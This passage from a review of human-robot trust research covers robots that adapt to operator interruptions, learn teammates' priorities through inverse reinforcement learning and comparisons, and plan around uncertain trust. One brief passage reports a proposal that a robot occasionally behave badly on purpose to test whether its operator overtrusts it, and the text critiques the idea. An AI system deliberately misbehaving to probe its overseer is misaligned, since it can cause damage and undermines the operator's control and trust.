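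This test is quite lenient. If every weight is 1 and an operator interrupts 40% of drives at random, the score has an 88% chance of reaching +5 before it reaches −5, so the robot will usually settle on a behaviour that she keeps interrupting 40% of the time. Moving both thresholds further from zero would make this more likely, because the score tends to rise whenever she allows more than half the drives. To be stricter, the robot would have to give completed drives less weight than interrupted ones.

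The robot also stops evaluating a behaviour once it has accepted that behaviour. Floyd and colleagues point out that an operator who normally wants speed would probably want something else if the robot were carrying hazardous material. A robot that had already settled on driving fast for her would not detect the change.

### Searching by trial and error

In the simulated town, the robot could change two settings. Its speed ranged from 0.5 to 10 metres per second in steps of 0.5, and its padding, the distance it tried to keep from obstacles, ranged from 0.1 to 2 metres in steps of 0.1. This gave 400 combinations, and the robot began each trial with one picked at random.

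Whenever a combination reaches −5, the robot records how long that took. It then finds the rejected combination that lasted longest and picks at random from the untried combinations that differ from it by the fewest changes. If 3 metres per second with 0.3 metres of padding lasted longest, the next try might be the same speed with 0.4 metres. The reasoning is that a behaviour that took a long time to reject probably did some things right, or did the wrong things less often. A similar behaviour should therefore be more likely to be accepted than one resembling a behaviour the operator rejected at once.

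Floyd and colleagues tested the search with three simulated operators in eBotworks, a simulator for unmanned vehicles. All three operators always stopped the robot if it got stuck, but they differed in how likely they were to stop it for taking more than 15 seconds or hitting an obstacle. Each operator ran the robot for 500 trials, and a trial ended when the robot found a behaviour that reached +5.

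| Simulated operator | Chance of stopping a late robot | Chance of stopping it after a collision | Trials in which the first behaviour was good enough | Average behaviours tried | Most tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 95% | 5% | 64% | 20.3 | 126 |
| Safety-focused | 5% | 95% | 76% | 2.8 | 19 |
| Balanced | 95% | 95% | 47% | 27.0 | 126 |

The averages combine trials that ended immediately with some very long searches. When the first behaviour failed, the robot tried about 55 in total for the speed-focused operator and 50 for the balanced one, compared with eight or nine for the safety-focused one. Each rejection takes at least five interrupted or failed commands, so the balanced operator had to put up with an average of at least 130 per trial. Floyd and colleagues concede that a real operator would be unlikely to keep using a robot that behaved badly for so long.

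The researchers attribute the longer searches for the balanced operator to the smaller number of behaviours it would accept. The robot's rule for choosing a starting point may also have lengthened the searches for both operators who cared about speed. These operators stopped nearly every slow drive at about the same moment, when the 15 seconds ran out. A very slow behaviour would therefore have taken about as long to reject as one that was almost fast enough, so the robot would have had little indication of which direction to search in. Collisions are more informative, since a robot that keeps further away from obstacles will usually drive for longer before it hits one.

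The robot ended up with roughly the behaviour one would expect. It always settled on at least 3.5 metres per second for the speed-focused and balanced operators, and at least 0.4 metres of padding for the safety-focused and balanced ones. But it stopped at the first acceptable behaviour instead of looking for the best. Its average padding was 1.0 metre for all three operators, the same as if it had picked at random, and it settled on speeds as high as 10 metres per second with the safety-focused operator. The cautious operator on the town drive would not be happy with that, but the simulated safety-focused operator objected only to collisions, so a near miss at full speed counted as a success.

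### Sensible behaviours that failed

Some combinations that looked as though they should work failed. The robot never settled on a padding of 0.9 metres for the speed-focused or balanced operator, because of a narrow gap between two objects on the route. With 0.8 metres of padding, it had enough room to drive through the gap easily. With 1.0 metre, it ruled the gap out and took a slightly longer but much easier route. With 0.9 metres, the gap was only just wide enough, so the robot slowed down to get through and ran out of time. The safety-focused operator seldom minded the delay.

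A padding of 2 metres failed with all three operators because it left the robot no route. Oddly, at a padding of 0.4 metres, the safety-focused operator accepted speeds below 5.5 and above 8.5 metres per second but not those in between. Further tests confirmed this.

An engineer who programmed the robot to treat more distance as safer would have missed all of these exceptions. Trial and error has the advantage of finding them without anyone having to understand the cause. However, the robot drove the same route every time, so it was learning about the street as well as the operator and could not separate the two. On another street, the awkward gap would have a different width, and 0.9 metres might be ideal.

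### Reusing earlier searches

A robot that has worked for dozens of operators can use case-based reasoning to avoid starting from nothing with the next one. This method stores solved problems and reuses the solution to the one most similar to the new problem. Each case lists the behaviours an operator rejected, how long each one lasted, and the behaviour the robot finally settled on. For example, the robot might have two cases in which it began by driving slowly and close to obstacles, at 2 metres per second with 0.2 metres of padding.

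| Operator | How long the first behaviour lasted | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried (stored case) | 76 seconds | 7 metres per second, 0.3 metres |
| Cautious (stored case) | 40 seconds | 3 metres per second, 1.2 metres |
| New operator | 42 seconds | Not yet known |

The new operator rejected the behaviour about as quickly as the cautious one did, so the robot tries 3 metres per second with 1.2 metres of padding. If she rejects that too, the robot adds it to her record and looks for the next most similar case. To compare two records, it pairs behaviours that are more than 95% similar, ignores any that only one operator has tried, and averages how similar the times are. If no case matches, it uses the random search and stores the result as a new case.

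Floyd and colleagues ran the same 500 trials with this version and added a condition in which the robot didn't know which of the three operators was in charge. The table shows the average number of behaviours tried. The last column shows the number expected from a robot that picks afresh from all 400 combinations after every rejection, and is not from the experiment.

| Operator | Random search | Stored cases | Picking afresh (calculated) |
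|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Any of the three | 14.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Stored cases were far better than the random search, even when the robot did not know who was in charge. But the random search seems to have been a weak baseline, judging by the calculated column. For the speed-focused operator, 64% of randomly picked first behaviours were good enough, so a robot that picked every behaviour at random would need about 1.6 tries on average (1/0.64). Picking this way does as well as the stored cases for two of the operators and nearly as well for the third. The random search did badly because it stayed close to behaviours that had already failed. Most of the improvement probably came from jumping to a different part of the range, and almost any jump would have helped.

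Stored cases should help much more when acceptable behaviours are rare. If only one combination in 100 suited an operator, random search would take about 100 tries, while a good stored case might still take one or two. A robot with many settings to adjust is more likely to face this problem. But it must first find an acceptable behaviour to store. The robot had to use random search in only 18 to 33 of each set of 500 trials, but those searches took nearly as long as before. Floyd and colleagues suggest supplying some cases in advance, or using a smarter search that would, for example, increase the padding after the robot is interrupted close to an obstacle.

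### Feedback and explanations

Letting the operator say what was wrong could also shorten the search considerably, because a comment such as "too slow" rules out every lower speed at once, while an interruption only counts against the current one. The researchers added this kind of feedback in 2015. Operators may be too busy to comment, and may use different words for the same complaint, so the robot learned a model of their feedback and used it to choose its next behaviour. This improved its adaptation in simulation.

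In *Incorporating Transparency During Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation*, Floyd and Aha (2016) had the robot use the operator's feedback to explain why it had changed its behaviour. For example, it might say that it had sped up because the operator found it slow. The robot drew on 25 cases from a simulated patrol, some from an operator who cared about speed and others from one who cared about detecting threats. These operators had given feedback at every opportunity, which busy people would not do. Floyd and Aha (2017) based the explanations on information already in the stored cases, so the robot didn't have to collect anything extra.

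In both studies, the explanations closely matched the simulated operator's view of what had been wrong. In practice, such explanations could give an operator a chance to correct a misunderstanding. If she stopped the robot because headquarters had changed the destination, and it tells her that it will drive more slowly from now on, she can tell it not to. But a match with a simulated operator shows only that the robot identified the right reason, not that a person would understand the explanation or trust the robot more after hearing it.

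### What an interruption means

The method depends on interruptions being complaints. Floyd and colleagues support this by citing the 2012 measure, which they say aligns closely with people's answers to trust questionnaires and counts the operator's warnings to the robot. But the warnings went to the operator. Kaniarasu and colleagues reanalysed data from Desai and colleagues' 2012 driving experiment, in which an audio message after each wrong turn told the operator how many wrong turns there had been and what the penalties were.

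Among people who switched the robot's autonomy up or down in response to a warning, those who had heard more warnings before switching trusted the robot less, a moderate correlation (r = −0.40). They also spent more of their time in full autonomy (r = 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when the robot kept failing, people could no longer tell its mistakes from their own and accepted the easier way of driving. If so, Floyd and colleagues' score would rise during these long stretches of autonomy, even though these people trusted the robot less.

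Most changes to the robot's autonomy level also had no obvious link to a mistake it had just made. In the runs where its reliability dropped, only 39 of the 400 changes people made followed a warning.

How soon people interrupt a robot also depends on their experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four sets of tunnels. In each set, they could step in once by giving the robot a new point to head for. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, so any difference in timing came from the people, not the robot. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot.

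Novices tended to act on visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators waited to see whether it would recover. One participant with moderate experience gave the robot 10 to 20 seconds before intervening. The difference is less certain than it looks because the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four people. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure trust, so the novices may also have trusted the robot less.

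This would be a problem for a robot that learns from interruptions. A novice could push a behaviour down to −5 when an experienced operator with the same priorities would have let the robot recover and finish. The robot would probably also match the two to different stored cases, since it compares operators by how quickly they reject its behaviour.

The operator might also be wrong to interrupt. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, the robot did not cover significantly more area after a novice stepped in than when left alone, and in one of the four tunnel systems it did better without help. A robot that changed its behaviour after every run of interruptions would sometimes abandon a behaviour that was working well. Asking the operator might be better than guessing. Of the 27 participants, 25 said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred it to ask. They were not asked about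 a robot asking why they had stopped it, but they might welcome a short question about that too.

### Unnoticed overtrust and the missing human trials

Under this score, more trust counts as better. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha explained in *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning* (2015) that people may underuse a robot they don't trust, even if it has skills the team needs. That is a good reason to correct undertrust, but an operator who has stopped paying attention also stops interrupting. Every drive then adds a point to the robot's score, and the robot may settle on a behaviour she would have rejected if she had been watching.

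Floyd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot could occasionally behave badly on purpose. If the operator didn't stop it, the robot would tell her that she was trusting it too much. This might catch some overtrust, but bad driving can do damage even when it is a test. The warning would also be wrong if she had let the robot carry on because another emergency needed her attention.

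The experiments could not reveal any of these problems because the researchers built the simulated operators to fit the score's assumptions. The operators never lost concentration, changed the destination or gave up on the robot, and they stopped it only for being late, hitting something or failing. The experiments therefore show that the search can work if operators interrupt for the reasons the robot assumes, but they provide no evidence that real people do.

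No published study appears to have tested the method with human operators. In *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016) describe the experiments in the book's chapter on the method as simulations of a patrol. The researchers were still planning user studies then, and their 2017 article again reported results from a simulation. Jiang and colleagues' study does not fill the gap, because their robot never adapted to anyone. In its longest search, the simulated speed-focused operator sat through 125 bad behaviours. A trial with people would need to let them switch the robot off for good and record how many bad behaviours they tolerated before doing so.

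## How a robot learns a teammate's priorities from choices and comparisons

Floyd and colleagues' robot has to try one behaviour after another because it never learns what its operator cares about. If it could estimate how much she minds a close pass compared with a second's delay, it could predict which route she would want on a street new to both of them. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of estimate by working backwards from a person's choices to a reward function that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function and the robot learns how to act.

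One choice is rarely enough to identify a teammate's reward function, because many reward functions would explain the same choice. The Bayesian version of the method therefore gives every candidate reward function a probability and updates these probabilities after each choice.

### The formulas

Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, applied this method to a search mission like the one in their earlier work on trust. At each site, a drone reports how likely it is that a gunman is inside, and a robot advises the person on whether to send in an armoured robot first. The armoured robot protects her health but costs time. The advising robot scores the outcome like this:

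reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

The two weights add up to 1, so the robot only has to learn one of them. A person with a health weight of 0.8 has a time weight of 0.2, and minds losing a point of health four times as much as losing a point of time.

People don't always pick the option that suits them best, so the robot allows for some inconsistency. If the person decides for herself:

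chance of choosing protection = exp(*k* × *P*) / (exp(*k* × *P*) + exp(*k* × *N*))

Here *P* is her expected reward with protection, *N* is her expected reward without it, and *k* is her rationality. If *k* is 0, she chooses at random. The higher *k* is, the more reliably she picks the better option.

She may also follow the advice simply because she trusts the robot. The robot assumes that she does so with a probability equal to her trust, which it estimates with the Beta-distribution model, and that she otherwise decides for herself. She therefore refuses only if she makes up her own mind and wants the opposite:

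chance of refusing = (1 − trust) × chance of choosing the opposite

In all other cases she accepts the advice.

After she has acted, the robot updates its belief in each possible health weight:

new belief ∝ old belief × chance that someone with that weight would have done what she did

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. It estimates her weight as the average of its beliefs.

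The estimate also helps the robot track her trust. It counts its advice as a success only if, judged by her weights, following the advice turned out at least as well as ignoring it. A driving robot using the same rule would not count a fast drive past a row of obstacles as a success with the cautious operator.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to health weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The person's trust is 0.6, the chance of a threat is 0.5 and her rationality is 1. She loses 10 points of health if she meets a threat without protection, and 10 points of time if she sends in the armoured robot. The robot advises her to go straight in.

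| | If her health weight is 0.2 | If it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with protection | −8 | −2 |
| Expected reward without it | −1 | −4 |
| Chance that she would choose protection herself | 0.09% | 88% |
| Chance that she refuses the advice | 0.04% | 35% |
| Chance that she accepts it | 99.96% | 65% |
| Robot's belief before she acts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Belief if she refuses | 0.001 | 0.999 |
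| Belief if she accepts | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With a health weight of 0.2, for example, she always loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if she uses protection. If she goes in without it, she loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points when there is a threat, for an average loss of 1 point.

If she refuses the advice, the robot becomes almost certain that her health weight is 0.8. If she accepts it, the robot's belief in 0.8 falls only from 0.5 to about 0.39. A refusal changes the robot's belief more because, in the model, she refuses only if she makes up her own mind and wants protection. Someone with a health weight of 0.2 would want protection here only about once in 1,100 decisions. She might accept the advice because she agrees with it or because she trusts the robot, and someone with a health weight of 0.8 could easily accept it out of trust.

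The more she trusts the robot, therefore, the less it learns from an acceptance and the more slowly it learns her priorities. If her trust were 0.9, accepting would lower the robot's belief that her weight is 0.8 only to 0.48, but if she had no trust, that belief would fall to 0.11. Her trust doesn't affect what the robot learns from a refusal, because it reduces the chance of refusing by the same proportion for both weights.

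The robot becomes nearly certain after a refusal because it assumes that people are very consistent. With a rationality of 0.1 instead of 1, the same refusal would raise the belief in 0.8 only to 0.62. With a rationality of 1, a person who cared mostly about time could press the wrong key once and convince the robot that she cared mostly about health, and it would start advising protection. If the later sites were just like the first, she would have to refuse that advice three times before the robot lowered its estimate of her health weight enough to change its advice back.

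### Two experiments with the search task

Bhat and colleagues compared three versions of the advising robot:

- The **non-learner** assumed that the person's weights were the same as its own.
- The **non-adaptive learner** estimated the person's weights and used them to predict her trust and her choices, but still based its advice on its own weights.
- The **adaptive learner** adopted the estimated weights as its own.

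Each participant completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each version, and the order varied between participants. Meeting a gunman without protection reduced health by 5 points, and deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds. Participants rated their trust after every site.

The two experiments differed in the robot's prior. In the first, with 30 students, the researchers gave the robot a good prior by running the learning method on data from earlier participants, most of whom cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 students, the robot initially treated every weight as equally likely.

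| | Good prior: non-learner | Good prior: non-adaptive | Good prior: adaptive | No good prior: non-learner | No good prior: non-adaptive | No good prior: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
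| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 31 |
| Team performance | 61 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 52 |

When the robot lacked a good prior on its teammate's priorities, adapting to them raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65, increased intended reliance and lowered workload. A robot that learned the priorities but didn't adapt to them did about as badly as one that didn't learn, probably because people can't tell that a robot has learned their priorities unless its advice changes.

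The increase in matching choices is weaker evidence, because a robot that has learned what someone would do anyway will agree with her more often even if she ignores all its recommendations.

Team performance did not change significantly in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues measured it by weighting the health and time left at the end according to the weights each participant had stated before the mission. They suggest that people could already make good decisions from the drone's threat report and the search times on the screen. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* says that adapting improved team performance, but in the paper only participants' impression of their own performance improved significantly.

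When the robot started with a good prior, adapting did not increase trust. People also said they would rely on the adaptive learner less than on the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable. This is plausible, since one stray refusal can move its estimate a long way. But the difference in reliance was the only significant one among the seven measures in that experiment, so it could also be chance.

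The experiments suggest that the robot mainly needed reasonable weights, and that fitting them to each individual mattered less. In the first experiment, even the non-learner earned more trust than the adaptive learner did in the second, although the participants were different people. The robots that didn't adapt in the second experiment were also weak baselines. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) set these robots' weights from the same uniform prior, which puts the health weight at 0.5. If losses of health and time are the same size, as in the worked example, a robot with that weight will advise protection only if a threat is certain. Participants who cared about their health had good reason not to trust such a robot.

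Learning each person's priorities should matter more when people differ more. These participants were all students at one university and mostly agreed that health came first, so average priorities suited nearly everyone. A team with both hurried and cautious operators would be a harder test of using an average.

The positive result also has less support than the number of publications suggests. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* found the same pattern with 12 students from the university, but the researchers were still collecting data, so these were probably the first 12 of the 24. A later book chapter reports on the same 24 people.

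### Why a mismatch matters more when risk is high

The chapter also describes a simulation in which Bhat and colleagues paired people with robots that had different health weights from theirs. When 30% of the sites contained a threat, the mismatch reduced trust in the robot only slightly. When 70% did, cautious people lost much of their trust in bold robots.

This is because the simulated people judged advice by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if they had done the opposite. Going straight in always looks right when the building turns out to be empty. If a robot always advises going straight in, even a very cautious person will consider it right 70% of the time when threats are rare, but only 30% of the time when they are common. People with a health weight below 0.5 never regret going in, since they would rather lose 10 points of health than 10 points of time. Adapting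 to them therefore earned no more trust than keeping the health weight at 0.5.

Even with a perfect match, trust was generally low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. With a health weight of 0.95, protection is worth the time it takes whenever the chance of a threat is above about 5%. At sites where the chance is 10%, the robot will advise protection every time, and nine times out of ten the building will hold no threat. This advice is right by the person's own weights, but she judges it in hindsight by each result, so the robot seems to her to keep wasting her time.

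Bhat and colleagues conclude that value alignment is necessary for trust only when risk is high. That prediction is reasonable, but it rests on simulated people who followed the same formulas the robot used to model them. The experiment with 24 students had threats at 23 of its 40 sites, so it fits the prediction for high risk but doesn't test the one for low risk. Whether a robot should adopt a teammate's priorities when they make the team do worse is a separate question.

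### Learning from pairwise comparisons

A robot can also learn someone's priorities by showing her two options and asking which she prefers. This avoids the problem of separating agreement from trust, since the robot isn't recommending either of them. The usual choice formula has the same form as before:

chance of preferring A to B = exp(*k* × reward of A) / (exp(*k* × reward of A) + exp(*k* × reward of B))

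*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the general version, in which the probability of any path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With only two paths, this reduces to the formula above.

On the town drive, the fast route takes 12 seconds with three close passes, and the careful route takes 20 seconds with none. Suppose *k* is 0.2, and the robot starts with equal probabilities that its new operator gives each close pass a weight of 1 or 5. She says she prefers the careful route. Someone with a weight of 1 would say so 27% of the time, and someone with a weight of 5 would say so 80% of the time, so the robot raises the probability of the higher weight from 50% to 75%.

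How much the robot learns depends on which question it asks. If neither route has close passes and one is slower, both kinds of operator will probably pick the faster one, and the answer won't help the robot tell them apart. Active methods therefore look for pairs where the remaining candidates predict different choices.

Comparisons become tiring when there are many settings. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to compare videos of a kitchen robot that varied in its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed only about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed. But testing every pair is the slowest way to use comparisons, so we can learn little from this result about methods that choose their questions well.

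Preferences can also depend on combinations of features. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. A formula that scores speed and silence separately and adds the scores would rank the fast, silent robot highest, even though she dislikes it. Engineers can add a penalty for the combination, but only if they think of it or have enough comparisons to discover it.

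### Predicting preferences from body language

A robot that could tell from a person's behaviour which of two movements she preferred would not have to keep asking her. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, published in January 2026, tested this in a chemical-mixing task. Each participant held out a beaker while a robot arm brought over another and poured its contents in. The researchers told participants that the chemicals were hazardous, but the beakers held coarse salt.

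Fourteen people did the task 16 times each. The robot varied how long it took to reach the pouring position (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body (52 to 65 cm) and how high it lifted the beaker. After each new movement, participants said whether that movement or their favourite so far made them trust the robot more. An algorithm used the answers to choose the next movement, which was sometimes close to the current favourite and sometimes quite different. This gave 15 comparisons per person, or 210 in total.

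The researchers then trained models to predict each answer from what had changed between the two movements. The models used people's attention to the task, how quickly they started moving, how far their heads moved and how closely their hand speed matched the robot's. They also used the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. The best model was right 84% of the time.

This figure is probably too high. Because 210 examples are few for training, the researchers generated 630 artificial ones, giving each the most common label among its five nearest real examples. They appear to have split the data into training and test sets only afterwards. If so, most of the test examples were artificial, and many closely resembled training examples. Each person's answers could also appear in both sets, so the figure doesn't show how well the model would do with someone whose answers it wasn't trained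 on. The researchers have not yet tried the model on a working robot.

The patterns in the data may be more useful than the accuracy of the predictions. Reaction time and attention to the task contributed most to the predictions. People did not consistently prefer smoother paths, perhaps because they seemed slow. The same behaviour could also indicate opposite preferences in different people. Participant 6 tended to prefer the new movement when paying more attention to the task, while participant 14 tended to prefer it when paying less. With 15 comparisons per person, such differences could be partly chance, but a robot that interpreted everyone's attention the same way might make its movements worse for some people.

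The answers also show only which movement a person trusted more. Someone who distrusted both would still have had to choose one, so a robot could keep improving by this measure without that person ever trusting it enough to depend on it.

### Preferences stated in ordinary language

All these methods assume that the robot already tracks whatever the person cares about. If someone keeps choosing paths that avoid her laptop, but the robot has no measure of distance to the laptop, it will attribute her choices to something else that it does measure, such as height above the table. She could put it right by saying "don't spill coffee on my laptop". *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system called FLEX that uses a language model to interpret corrections like this one. FLEX makes up to three kinds of change to the list of features the robot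 considers:

- It **adds** a missing feature, such as distance to the laptop.
- It **generalises** a feature that is too narrow, so that the robot also keeps away from phones.
- It **masks** a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simple navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. When the language model instead rewrote the whole list in one step, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99.

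Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated robot arm in tasks such as carrying coffee. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding their intent than a version that could only add features and another that could only remove them. However, the researchers had told participants which preference to express, so the study shows that people could communicate an assigned preference but does not show that FLEX could discover their own. FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter, so "stay even further away" would not change a feature's weight.

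The system relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. They used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But no model can infer that someone wants the robot to keep away from a worthless old mug unless she mentions it, and unusual preferences like that are the main reason to personalise a robot.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) also uses language models to produce the weights. Participants looked at images and described how they wanted a robot to move in each setting, including its speed, its distance from people and obstacles, and whether to take a short or long route. The models turned these descriptions into rules for different situations and then into numerical weights. Participants judged the rules and the explanations but never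 saw a robot act on them. Someone who agrees that a robot should "keep a comfortable distance" may still find that the weight assigned to that rule is far too small.

Shankar and colleagues' study has the same gap. After watching the kitchen robot, participants said what they thought of it in 4 to 226 words. A language model used a framework from occupational therapy to infer the physical and psychological needs behind the comments, then turned those needs into rules for the robot. Participants found commenting much less demanding than comparing pairs of videos. Commenting took about six minutes, compared with about four for an ordinary questionnaire. Participants mostly approved of the resulting rules and said they would be willing to use the robot, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But people are likely to approve of rules based on what they have just said, and nobody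 tested whether the rules made participants more comfortable with a moving robot.

### What happened when robots acted on stated preferences

In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) tested a physical robot. Before starting work, people described their goal in ordinary language and taught the robot commands of their own. A language model then used this information to suggest the next step, and the robot waited for approval before acting. Nine people packed lunch bags with this robot and with one that only followed instructions.

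Packing took 11.6 minutes with ProVox and 19.0 minutes with the other robot. Setting up ProVox took another 5.6 minutes, so it saved less than two minutes on a single job, though it would save more on longer jobs. Participants rated ProVox significantly higher for ease of use and helpfulness. They also rated it 22.5% higher for trust, but with only nine participants this difference was not significant.

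In a separate test with 26 people, five taught the robot a command called "pack", which they used for three different sequences of actions. Grannen and colleagues also give an example of how such a command can reflect trust. One user lets the robot pick up an object and put it in the bag with one command, while a more hesitant user splits this into two commands so that he can check the first step. The robot learns from his commands how much independence he wants to give it, as well as what he wants in the bag.

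A robot can also store a correct instruction in an unsuitable form. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people tell a robot arm where to put an object in a container. In one condition, participants spoke to a human expert who steered the arm. In the other, they spoke to a voice agent that matched keywords to positions without using a large language model. The researchers then rearranged the other objects to test whether the robot could still follow the preference.

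The voice agent packed objects as well as the expert when people wanted things tightly packed or grouped by type, but the study could not establish this when they wanted to protect something fragile. Its grouping got worse after the objects were rearranged because it had stored "group it with Object 2" as a direction and a distance.

Eight of the 12 participants found the expert and the voice agent equally easy to instruct. Five thought the expert was more reliable, three chose the voice agent and four saw no difference. The expert's lead was small, and people had reason to be wary of the voice agent because it did not let them check its interpretation before the arm moved. Kotapati and colleagues recommend that voice agents confirm their interpretation of an instruction before acting. This would also let people catch a mistake before it reduced their trust in the robot.

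### When preferences change

Bhat and colleagues' method assumes that a person's weights stay the same throughout the mission. In the University of Michigan's announcement, Bhat says the next step is to drop this assumption, because someone running out of time may start taking more risks.

Such changes are hard to detect because the update formula counts old choices as much as new ones. In the worked example, suppose the person refuses to go in without protection at the first three sites. The robot's belief in a health weight of 0.8 is then about 900 million times its belief in 0.2. If she later decides that time matters more, she will have to refuse protection at ten sites, a quarter of a 40-site mission, before the robot's advice changes. Giving older choices less weight would help the robot adapt faster, but it would also make the robot more likely to mistake a slip for a change of mind.

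Some apparent changes in preference have a cause the robot can observe. If an operator wants speed on ordinary drives and caution when the robot carries hazardous material, the robot could keep separate weights for the two situations, much as the navigation system keeps separate rules. The robot would then need enough evidence from each situation, or a description of what she wants in both.

A preference may also change because trust does. The cautious operator might want the robot to stay well clear of obstacles partly because she doubts its steering. After 50 clean drives, she might be happy for it to pass closer. A robot that treated her early choices as a fixed priority would keep driving more cautiously than she now wanted. Similarly, the occupational therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study pointed out that the system would not reduce the robot's announcements as a user became more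 comfortable with it unless the user asked.

Bhat and colleagues cite some evidence from Natarajan and colleagues that people trust self-driving cars more if the cars continually adapt their driving style to users' changing preferences.

### When teammates disagree

In these experiments, the robot advised or acted for only one person at a time. In a team, adapting to one person can make the robot worse for another. A simple solution is to average the teammates' weights. Suppose the hurried and cautious operators share the driving robot, which can also take a 15-second middle route with one close pass.

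| Route | Hurried operator (weight 1) | Cautious operator (weight 5) | Average weight (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −15 | −27 | −21 |
| Middle | −16 | −20 | −18 |
| Careful | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Averaging works well here. The middle route scores only one point below the hurried operator's favourite, and the cautious operator likes it as much as the careful route.

But sometimes there is no middle option, as when a team entering a building must either send in the armoured robot first or not. If one member has a health weight of 0.2 and another has 0.8, the average is 0.5, and with the losses in the worked example the robot will advise protection only if a threat is certain. The cautious member would be overruled at almost every site and could reasonably stop trusting the robot, even though it had learned her priorities perfectly. Averaging also assumes that a point means as much to one person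 as to another, which their choices can't establish.

At a minimum, the robot needs to keep a separate estimate of each person's priorities. If it pooled everyone's choices, two consistent people with opposite priorities would look like one inconsistent person.

The robot also needs a rule for whose priorities count. In the packing study, the resident decided what she wanted and the expert decided how the arm could do it. A search team could give the person entering the building the final say on protection, since she is the one at risk, and let the team leader set the overall deadline. Some teammates would still be unhappy with the robot's advice, but one who knew the rule could tell whether the robot had misunderstood her or had followed someone else's priorities.

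## How a robot plans when its teammate's trust is uncertain

A robot that has learned its teammate's priorities can still do things in the wrong order. Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues noticed this when people cleared a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle everything on the table, but people new to it stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break. If the arm had started with something unbreakable, they might have let it move the glass later. The researchers built a planner that takes this into account. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes both the original version, first published in 2018, and a later extension to robots that fail.

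### What each object is worth

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is reaching for and either lets it continue or picks the object up herself. The team scores points for each outcome.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
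| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If the robot's chance of success is *p*, letting it try the glass is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, or 12*p* − 9. This is more than the 0 points for intervening only if *p* is above 75%. For the can, the threshold is 67%, and with a bottle the person loses nothing by letting the robot try. Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the can but not the glass. The newcomers were probably right to intervene given what they believed, but they undertrusted the arm, which was more reliable than they thought.

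### Planning around something hidden

The robot can see which objects are still on the table but not how much the person trusts it. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. Like OPTIMo, the robot keeps a belief about the person's trust, with a probability for each of seven levels, and updates it after everything she does. It then picks the action with the highest expected total score over all the objects left to move. An action that earns few points can therefore be worth taking because it raises her trust or because her response shows how much she trusts the robot.

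Suppose only one bottle and the glass are left, and the robot never fails. The person is equally likely to have low or high trust, and she will let the robot take the bottle either way. She lets it take the glass 20% of the time if her trust is low and 90% if her trust is high. Seeing the robot move the bottle turns low trust into high trust 40% of the time.

| Order | Chance that her trust is high when the robot reaches for the glass | Chance that she lets it take the glass | Expected points |
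|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, then bottle | 50% | 55% | 2.65 |
| Bottle, then glass | 70% | 69% | 3.07 |

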